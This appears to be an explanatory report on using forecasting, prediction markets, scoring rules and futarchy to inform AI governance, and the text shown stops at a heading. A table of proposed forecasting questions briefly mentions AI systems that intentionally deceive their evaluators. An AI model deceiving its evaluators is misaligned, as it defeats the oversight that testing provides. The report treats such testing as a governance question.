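# Using forecasting and institutional design to steer AI development

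## What forecasts and incentives could add to decisions about AI

Forecasting means attaching explicit probabilities to future events. Institutional design means choosing the rules, payments and penalties under which people and organisations act. Researchers have proposed both as ways to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, governments and funders often have to make decisions before anyone knows what a new system will do. Companies decide whether to release a model or hold it back for more tests, and governments decide, sometimes quickly, whether to require a safeguard. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

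### Two separate problems

Decisions about AI can go wrong for lack of information, when the people making them don't know what a system will do and would choose differently if they did. They can also go wrong because of poor incentives. The people deciding may know enough and still accept a risk that the rest of society would refuse, because most of the harm would fall on others. Economists know this problem from pollution. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) writes that AI companies "don't fully internalize the downside risk to society".

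The information problem is partly an incentive problem, because producing good forecasts about AI pays badly. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) describes enormous disagreement among experts about AI's economic effects and argues that few people have a strong financial reason to work out which jobs will shrink and when. *How AI will save prediction markets* raises a free-rider problem, which is that when someone pays for a public forecast, everyone else can use it for free.

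Prediction markets, expert panels and AI forecasters address the information problem. Liability (making a developer pay for harm it causes), insurance, rewards and penalties address the incentive problem. Some rules combine both kinds of tool. A forecast trigger requires a set action when a forecast probability crosses a stated threshold. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model shows a stated capability, and it can work without a forecast. None of these tools determines what people ought to want. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different constraints.

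### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast puts a number on an event that somebody can later check, such as a 30% chance that a certain company releases a certain model by 1 July. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, said at a June 2026 panel that the number matters because a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He also said that experts with high status have little reason to be more exact, since a clear number mostly gives them a chance to be wrong.

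A single forecast reveals little about the forecaster, because an event with a 30% chance may or may not happen. Over many forecasts, we can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. If 8% of model releases led to a serious incident, someone who answered 8% every time would be well calibrated but couldn't help anyone tell a dangerous release from a safe one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. For yes-or-no events, sharp forecasts are those close to 0 or 100%.

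The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Gneiting and Raftery use a form that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same form. They should also cover the same questions, since some are much harder than others.

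Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 80%. If she states 80%, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100%, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and if she retreats to 60% she also expects 0.20. A forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, stating one's true probability gives the highest expected reward. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that a linear score for continuous quantities is intuitively appealing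 but not proper.

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. Tetlock identified such people through forecasting tournaments. He attributes their accuracy less to inside knowledge than to thinking in probabilities, updating on new evidence and committing to specific numbers. It is less clear that the skill carries over to distant questions about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that a maxim like "things will change more slowly than you think" may work well over short periods but badly over long ones, and that forecasters may not know where their intuitions came from.

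A prediction market estimates the probability of an event through trading. People buy and sell a contract that pays, for instance, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%, which *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes as the participants' collective prediction. This reading is approximate because, for example, traders who buy the contract as insurance against the event may push its price away from the odds they believe in.

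### Unconditional, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to make the AI company OpenAI add biosecurity safeguards to a future model, such as screening the customers who ask high-risk biology questions. Abaluck works out the forecasting side of such a case with a hypothetical GPT-7, and three different probabilities are in play:

- An **unconditional forecast** is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people by 1 June 2029, whatever anyone does in the meantime.
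- A **conditional forecast** is the probability of that incident given that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to the general public before 1 June 2028 without the safeguards.
- A **causal forecast** is an estimate of what the probability would be if the regulator imposed the safeguards, or if OpenAI had to do without them, whatever would otherwise have led to either.

The conditional and causal figures can differ a lot. Suppose OpenAI would leave out the safeguards only if its tests had found the model useless to an attacker. The conditional probability of disaster without safeguards would then be low, but that would not show that safeguards do nothing. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what each action would cause are in principle more relevant to a decision, but argues that conditional forecasts can at least indicate that some action is needed, even if not which one.

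Unconditional forecasts are less useful to decision-makers. In 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would declare a safety pause on its large training runs by the end of 2025. 85 forecasters took part, and their combined estimate was at one point 2.5%. An official could infer that a voluntary pause was unlikely, but not whether a compulsory one would make anybody safer. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made so little use of forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether a particular action would change that chance.

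### When a forecast is worth having

The value of information is how much having a forecast beforehand improves the expected outcome of a decision. Suppose delaying a model's release causes a certain loss of 10 units but prevents a loss of 100 units that otherwise has an 8% chance of happening. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8 units, so releasing is better. Delaying becomes better once the chance of harm passes 10%.

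Suppose the company can first commission a forecast that is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, which keeps the average at 8%, as calibration requires. At 2% the company releases the model, at an expected cost of 2. At 14% it delays, at a cost of 10 instead of the expected 14 from release. The average of 2 and 10 is 6, compared with 8 without the forecast, so the company should pay up to 2 for it. If the forecast could only be 7% or 9%, the company would release in either case. The expected cost would stay at 8, and the forecast would be worth nothing, however well calibrated it was. With perfect foresight, the company would delay only in the 8% of cases where the harm would otherwise occur, at an expected cost of 0.8, so no forecast of this harm can be worth more than 7.2.

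A more accurate forecast is therefore not always more useful. Gneiting and Raftery describe choices between acting and waiting by a cost-loss ratio, which is 10 to 100 in the example. The Brier score in effect gives all such ratios equal weight, but the company faces only one. If a forecaster moves from 60% to 90% on an event that then happens, her Brier score improves but the company's decision stays the same.

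So far the company has treated the whole harm as its own. Suppose instead that it would bear the full cost of delay but only 20 of the 100 in harm, with the public bearing the other 80. Even at a forecast of 14%, the company's expected loss from release is 2.8, far below the 10 that delay would cost it. It therefore releases whatever the forecast, and a forecast that was worth 2 to it is now worth nothing. Full liability without the forecast also leads to release, because at 8% the company's expected loss is 8, still less than the cost of delay. Only full liability and the forecast together reduce the expected cost to society from 8 to 6. This result depends on the numbers. A regulator who counted the public's losses could use the forecast directly, and liability might push the company to find a safeguard cheaper than delay.

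Forecasting researchers also use "value of information" to mean how much the answer to one question can be expected to shift a forecaster's belief about another. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, most of them AI and existential-risk experts, turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The ratio is rough because it rests on eight forecasters, but it suggests that popular questions are often not the ones whose answers would change people's minds. This measure counts a shift in belief even if no decision changes,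 so the forecast of 7% or 9% would have some value on it.

### The decisions in view

*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes four questions that forecasters could start with, listed below beside the decisions they bear on most directly. Its author first meant to ask whether AI companies would break their published safety commitments, but found many of them too vague for a forecasting question. Anthropic, for instance, committed to making it "unlikely" that outsiders without state backing could steal a model, without defining the word. A regulator trying to enforce such a commitment would have the same problem.

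| Question | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025, will the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors have filled all its seats, with two directors expert in AI safety or security, and with no credible reports that staff do not know when the board should dismiss the chief executive? | How far governments, employees and customers should rely on a company's internal checks |
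| If Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI has by the end of 2026 built a model that crosses OpenAI's "critical" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, will at least one such company break a material safety commitment by the end of 2027? | Whether to accept voluntary commitments or to legislate |
| By the end of 2028, will US law require outside testing before the public release of some AI systems, and forbid the release of those above a danger threshold until they pass further outside checks? | Whether advocates should put their effort into if-then rules, and whether companies and auditors should build testing capacity early |
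| If US law does require this, will it also require tests for whether a system intentionally deceives its evaluators? | Whether funders should pay now for research on such tests |

Other decisions lie outside the essay's scope. Abaluck considers government decisions on whether to permit individual training runs and releases. Fradkin and colleagues consider which degree a student should take, which occupations a firm should hire for, and which workers a government should retrain. Training a displaced bookkeeper takes years, and the new occupation must exist when the training ends. Donors have to choose between research projects. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what a grant to the AI safety group Timaeus would achieve at different levels of funding. It judged the most relevant fact for the decision to be that Timaeus had since merged into a larger non-profit and no longer had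 a funding shortage of its own.

### Organisations and positions

Metaculus combines forecasts from the public and pays a smaller group of professionals with strong records. Polymarket and Kalshi run real-money prediction markets, which now handle billions of dollars in trades each month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Manifold's markets use play money. Good Judgment Inc. awards the official title of Superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters about topics such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. ForecastBench, a project led by the institute's research director Ezra Karger, compares AI systems with superforecasters.

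People who want better decisions about AI disagree about which of these tools deserve the effort. Fradkin and colleagues want AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists to fund prediction markets on AI's effects. The economist Robin Hanson would give markets more authority. In his proposal, futarchy, citizens vote on goals and decision markets determine policy. Each option has its own conditional market, and the policies adopted are those that traders expect to meet the goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* emphasizes expert panels and conditional forecasts of policies' effects. Abaluck would give AI forecasters access to companies' code and research notes, and have regulators intervene, most naturally with a pause, when the forecast risk gets too high. Advocates of liability, insurance, rewards and penalties would start with what developers stand to gain or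 lose. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which can begin before anyone has an accurate forecast. Much of the disagreement is about how accurate forecasts about AI are, whether conditional forecasts show what a decision would cause, and whether the people in charge act on forecasts.

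## The case for sponsored prediction markets on AI

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI labs, large technology companies and donors fund two kinds of public contract, on jobs and on AI's capabilities, to make forecasting AI's effects more profitable. The job contracts would cover the size of the US labour force, and employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead. The capability contracts would pay out if, for example, a model reached a specified score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, or a machine passed Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Having both kinds would help, because if traders expected rapid gains in capability but little change in employment, the difference would suggest that they expect employers to adopt AI slowly.

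### Why the markets are missing

People trade in prediction markets on AI either to speculate or to hedge, which means insuring themselves against an outcome that would hurt them. A firm could in principle hedge against AI's effects on its labour costs, but firms have so far shown too little interest to support a market. That leaves speculators trading with each other. New traders avoid a market with few participants because prices are erratic, the spread between buying and selling prices is wide, and anyone who has done careful research can't buy much before her own purchases push the price up. The research therefore isn't worth doing, so the price stays uninformative.

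Forecasting contests partly fill the gap. Fradkin and his co-authors described those on Metaculus as small and poorly rewarded, but a Metaculus employee replied in the comments that its labour tournament had a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professionals. Contestants can win money but can't lose any, whereas traders risk their own capital, which the proposal counts as an advantage of markets. That advantage may be small, because *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that prices on Manifold were well calibrated and had Brier scores only slightly worse than those of Metaculus, even though Manifold's traders used play money that they could convert only into charitable donations.

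### What a sponsor pays for

A funder can start a market by offering to both buy and sell a contract, for instance buying at 48 cents and selling at 52, so that other people always have someone to trade with. But if well-informed traders buy thousands of contracts at 52 cents and the event happens, the funder has to pay them.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh prefer sponsorship, in which the sponsor deposits a sum and the platform pays it out to traders who post orders close to the current price or increase the amount available to trade. Those traders carry the risk. The sponsor knows the cost in advance and holds no position, which matters if the sponsor is an AI lab and the contract concerns its own products. Polymarket already offers sponsorship.

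Sponsors should judge the effect of their money by the accuracy of a market's prices, because narrower spreads don't guarantee better forecasts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.2 billion trades worth $61 billion, shows that markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors. It attributes this to obscure markets with wide spreads attracting specialists, while popular ones attract casual bettors. The finding doesn't show that narrowing the spread in a given market would make its forecasts less accurate. Fradkin and his colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much sponsorship a good price requires.

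### One labour contract and four tests

Under the proposal, a contract must have a verifiable outcome that is hard to game and that traders care about, and the underlying data must be stable. For example, a contract could pay $1 if the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports fewer than 1.2 million bookkeeping clerks in its estimates for 2028.

Anyone can verify the outcome by reading the published number. A contract on whether AI had eliminated 300,000 bookkeeping jobs could not be settled, because nobody can observe how many bookkeepers there would have been without AI. The price of the workable contract therefore reflects the combined effect of AI, recessions, retirements and everything else that affects bookkeeping. A student choosing a course needs that combined forecast, but an official who wants to know how much of the change AI caused would need other evidence.

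Contracts on AI models are often harder to settle. In March 2026 Polymarket opened a market on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos, a model known from a leak, and trading approached $3 million. On 9 June Anthropic released a related but more restricted model called Fable. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that the market's managers then added a condition counting any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", which infuriated people who had bet on other dates.

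The bookkeeping contract relies on a stable data source. The bureau publishes annual employment and wage estimates for about 830 occupations, and the series is unlikely to vanish, whereas a company might stop its voluntary disclosures. The contract's rules would still have to cover what happens if the bureau merges bookkeepers with another occupation or publishes late. The contract is also hard to manipulate, because a trader with a few million dollars could change the headcount of a small firm but not of an occupation with more than a million workers. A government employee who saw the figure before publication would still have an advantage.

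A sponsored market on AI could easily fail to attract traders. Unemployment contracts have so far drawn too little trading, though Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think that sponsors can fix this. Kalshi's early experience is discouraging. In 2021 it ran regular contracts on official COVID-19 figures, which were verifiable and plainly useful, but Asterisk found that the contracts averaged only $8,000 in trades each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price of one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, and they later did.

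### Hanson's market maker

A sponsor who does want to take both sides can limit the possible loss. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, described automated traders that work like an ordinary market when many people take part and like a scoring rule when hardly anyone does. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The software sells shares in each of *n* possible outcomes, and a share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If *q*ᵢ is the number of shares sold in outcome *i*, the software keeps track of a cost function:

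*C* = *b* ln(∑ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

A trader who buys shares pays the resulting increase in *C*. The current price of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The sponsor chooses *b*, which determines the market's liquidity. The larger *b* is, the less a given purchase moves the price.

With *b* = 100 and two outcomes, "yes" and "no", both prices start at 0.5 and *C* starts at 100 ln 2 = 69.3. A trader who believes that the chance of "yes" is 70% buys 84.7 "yes" shares, which raises their price to 0.7 and *C* to 120.4. She pays the difference of 51.1, or about 60 cents a share. If the event happens, she receives 84.7, a profit of 33.6. If it doesn't, she loses the 51.1.

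A trader's profit is *b* times the logarithm of the new price over the old price for the outcome that happens. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that each trader in effect faces a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, so a trader who plans only one trade and has enough money does best, on average, by moving the price to the probability she believes. One well-informed person is therefore enough to produce a forecast. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds that only the logarithmic rule lets people bet on one event given another without changing the probability of the second, which is useful for markets that choose between options.

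*LOPMM* (2026) uses the same formula for the sponsor's loss, which is *b* times the logarithm of the winning outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. The loss is largest when the closing price is near 1, so a sponsor who opens all *n* outcomes at equal prices can lose at most *b* ln *n*. That is 69.3 in the two-outcome example and 230.3 with ten outcomes. Unequal opening prices raise the limit. If "yes" opens at 5% and the event happens, the loss can reach 100 ln 20, or about 300. A sponsor of contracts on rare AI disasters would have to budget for this larger loss.

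A sponsor can also use the formula to work out how much it must risk to make research worthwhile. If the chance really is 70%, the trader in the example expects to make 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about $8.20, which is too little to justify a week of studying bookkeeping. With *b* = 50,000, she would expect about $4,100, and the sponsor could lose up to about $34,700. Running one such contract at each of three horizons for 830 occupations could cost sponsors up to about $86 million. AI companies could afford that, but a small charity would have to choose its questions carefully.

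### Money tied up for years

Long contracts also cost traders the interest they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a contract has a 60% chance of paying $1 in five years, stakes earn nothing, and a safe account earns 4% a year. The contract is worth 0.60/1.04⁵, or $0.49, today, so even a trader who is quite sure of the 60% should refuse to buy it at $0.55.

She may have no reason to bet against the event either. A "no" share has a 40% chance of paying, so it is worth $0.33 to her, and she'll buy it only when the "yes" price is above 67 cents. Between 49 and 67 cents she has no reason to trade, so the price can stay wrong by several points. For a one-year contract, the range is only 58 to 62 cents. An ordinary market is thus worst at pricing the five-year forecasts that would help someone choose a career. A platform could solve much of this problem by paying interest on stakes, and a sponsor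 could cover the cost.

### What people trade now

Trading in prediction markets has grown enormously but has produced little of what the proposal asks for. Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026) reports that monthly trading rose from more than $2 billion in August 2025 to $22.2 billion in February 2026, when Polymarket and Kalshi handled $17.9 billion of it. Asterisk calculates that about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. It classifies 6,797 of about 194,000 markets as potentially useful to someone other than the bettors. Monthly volume in those 6,797 markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million in early 2026.

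Markets on AI had drawn about $25 million by then, mostly on which company would have the best model on a certain date. Kalshi's markets each ran for a week and were settled using Arena, a website where visitors vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. Such forecasts were of little use to buyers or regulators. Interest in AI companies has since grown. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* put trading on Anthropic's stock market debut at tens of millions of dollars in October 2026, including $6 million on its timing.

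A few contracts bear more directly on government decisions. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) that on 10 October, traders saw a 40% chance of a pause within three weeks. So bettors will trade on AI governance when the question is dramatic and will be settled soon. Slow changes in employment are neither dramatic nor quickly settled, so sponsors would have to give traders another reason to bet on them.

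Evidence from Kalshi and Polymarket modestly supports the idea that more money would make prices more accurate in the proposed markets, whose contracts would run for years. Asterisk found that among markets lasting 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. It found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. The result for longer markets could also arise because traders prefer questions that are easier to forecast.

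### Forecasts hidden in bond prices

Economists have tried to extract forecasts about AI from financial markets, where investors already trade enormous sums over horizons of 30 years. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) does this using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them, so either belief should raise the real rate. In the simplest textbook model, that rate is roughly *ρ* + *γg*, where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and *ρ* is their impatience, including the yearly chance that they won't be alive to spend their savings. With *γ* = 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the rate. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so the paper concluded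 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong.

Later evidence on how interest rates react to AI news is puzzling. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and the pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases. To explain the falls, the textbook model would require the average release to have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098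 points. It would be odd for investors to draw either conclusion from good news about AI.

Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), shows that safe interest rates could fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models like this, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, expecting transformative AI raised interest rates.

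*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* interprets falling yields on US government debt as a sign of optimism about AI, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending and so makes the debt safer. Its calculations imply that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's value and, if investors fully allowed for it, lower yields by about 0.7 points.

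The basic finding also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study by adding models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was near zero. It is hard to see why similar technology would move growth expectations in opposite directions, so the release dates may coincide with other events, or investors may care about who receives the gains.

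Company spending gives a more optimistic picture. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, were forecast to invest about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi read this work as evidence of high but very uncertain growth expectations. The investment data show what a few firms are betting on, and those firms may be wrong.

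Bond markets are much more liquid than markets for AI contracts, but their prices are harder to interpret. Depending on the model, the same fall in yields can mean faster growth, slower growth or a smaller chance of disaster. The price of a contract on the number of bookkeepers in 2028 has a much clearer meaning, which is a good argument for paying to create one even when far larger markets exist.

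### Insiders

Prediction markets could reveal some of what employees of AI companies know and the public doesn't. For example, a contract might pay out if a lab announces by June that its new model has crossed a danger threshold. If an employee who has seen the test results buys "yes", the price jumps, and regulators get a warning months early. The online forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* makes this case for subsidising markets on events inside the labs. It also lists drawbacks: trades could leak dangerous information, people might behave worse if they expected leaks, and lab employees could grow even richer at everyone else's expense.

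Informed traders seem to set the prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which 3.14%, about 54,000, were responsible for most of the price movement towards the right answer. The analysis flagged 1,950 accounts as possibly using secret information. If those numbers are about right, most informed traders forecast well without secret information, so a market could still be useful without insiders.

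The public has learned little of importance from the suspicious trades on OpenAI. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information calculated that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes larger bets, including more than $309,000 from 13 new accounts in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the firm looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet, but a lucky newcomer could also fit that profile. Even if every flagged trader was an insider, the public gained at most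 a little advance notice of product launches and a change of chief executive.

Incentives probably explain this pattern. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* notes that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Insiders who know the date can make money quickly and with little risk. Someone who knows that a lab's safety testing is poor has no contract to trade, and the consequences may take years to appear.

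Insiders also take money from other traders, who may respond by leaving or by demanding wider spreads. *Polymarket-v1 Database* found larger forecast errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning trades by people who know more than those on the other side. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because such traders prefer uncertain questions. The market's design determines who loses money to insiders. Under Hanson's rule, an insider who trades first wins money from the sponsor, up to a known limit, and the sponsor gets information in return. On a sponsored exchange, she wins it from the people the sponsor pays to post orders, who will then want higher pay to continue.

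Companies have mostly decided that they don't want people trading on their secrets. OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 after an investigation found that the employee had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Its policy forbids using such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms that March for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found few others with an explicit rule. This is awkward for AI labs, because the proposal treats them as natural sponsors of markets in which their own staff would be the best-informed traders but could not take part.

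US law has moved in the same direction. On 23 April 2026 federal prosecutors brought their first indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, against Army master sergeant Gannon Van Dyke. They accuse him of making about $410,000 from classified information about the US operation in Venezuela, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). On 27 May the authorities charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million by trading on the company's unpublished list of popular searches. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* reports that he traded more than 20 contracts with nearly perfect accuracy.

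The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, had brought four such cases by October. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that an event contract has no shareholders to whom an insider could owe a duty, so the offence is misusing information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer. A separate provision covers information taken from the federal government, and would apply to an official who traded on unpublished job figures. The former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend a speech. This broke no duty to anyone, so the CFTC instead accused him of making misleading statements to manipulate the market, and he settled.

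Defendants can still contest the CFTC's authority, which covers event contracts only if they count as swaps, a class of financial contract. To qualify, the event must have possible economic consequences. The release of a major AI model would probably meet this requirement more easily than a list of popular searches. In theory, a lab could also permit its staff to trade, which might remove the breach of duty. But Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some platforms prohibit more than federal law does. A lab that wants its employees' forecasts could run an internal market, as Google and Microsoft have done, but outsiders would see the prices only if the lab published them.

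New rules may also determine what sponsors can do. Exchanges are already allowed to list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation, a standard described in Mondaq's *CFTC Regulatory Developments On Prediction Markets And Event Contracts*. A contract on a release date that one company controls could have trouble meeting that standard. In November 2026 the CFTC sent a final rule on prediction markets to the White House, and *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) links the rule to which contracts platforms can keep offering. On 3 December the CFTC proposed standards for incentive programmes, according to *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules* (Jarvis and Keely, 2026). These standards could cover payments to traders who post orders.

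### Manipulating a thin market

An AI company might want to make a disaster look less likely, and a campaigner might want to make it look more likely, especially if officials or journalists read the market price. Until recently, most researchers thought attempts to manipulate the price would fail, because a distorted price gives other traders an easy profit. The economist Colin Camerer tested this by placing large bets on randomly chosen racehorses. The bets moved the odds, but the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. However, Camerer cancelled his bets before the races, and regular racegoers may broadly agree on what the odds should be.

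In a much larger test between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone in 817 markets on Manifold. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A follow-up experiment, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. Markets recovered faster if they had more traders and more activity, or if Metaculus had a forecast on the same question.

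These markets were very thin, with 27 traders on average, and the experimenters excluded any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than about $2. The results are therefore weak evidence about a Polymarket contract with millions of dollars in trades, but they apply fairly well to a new contract on bookkeepers.

Hanson's rule suggests why small distortions last. With *b* = 50,000 and a true chance of 50%, someone who pushes the price to 55% has to stake about $5,300 but expects to lose only about $250. A trader who pushes it back expects to gain the same $250, which is little reward for finding out that the price is wrong. Pushing it to 70% means staking about $25,500 and expecting to lose about $4,400. A sponsored market would therefore resist large distortions much better than small ones, so a decision-maker shouldn't let a choice depend on a few percentage points.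 Raising *b* makes every distortion more expensive, but it raises the sponsor's cost in proportion. The Manifold results suggest that the sponsor could also pay a few good forecasters to publish their own estimates on the same question, which would cost less and give traders something to check the price against.

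## The case for choosing by conditional markets

An official can use a market on bookkeeping jobs to estimate what is likely to happen, but not to find out which policy would improve matters. Robin Hanson's futarchy uses markets to compare policies. Under the basic rule stated in *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. Elected representatives define national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards.

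### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best institutions we know of for gathering it, and that we can tell after the fact whether a country is rich and happy or poor and miserable.

He supports the first assumption by pointing to the huge differences in growth between countries, including democracies, and attributes much of the difference to policies that relevant experts already knew were bad. Putting those experts in charge wouldn't help for long, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Hiring them as advisers often fails too, since governments tend to use academics to justify decisions they have already made. With a market, nobody has to decide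 who the experts are. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop trading.

Conditional markets are attractive for AI policy because traders who bet on exaggerated claims about the cost of a law should expect to lose money, a penalty lobbyists don't face for making such claims. Much of the advice on AI policy comes from companies that would have to obey the rules and from campaigners who want stricter ones.

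To support the second assumption, Hanson cites comparisons between markets and other forecasters. Betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases. These markets predicted outcomes that would soon be known, and none was used to choose between policies. Hanson acknowledges that nobody had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, which supply much of the expert advice on AI.

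### How the bets work

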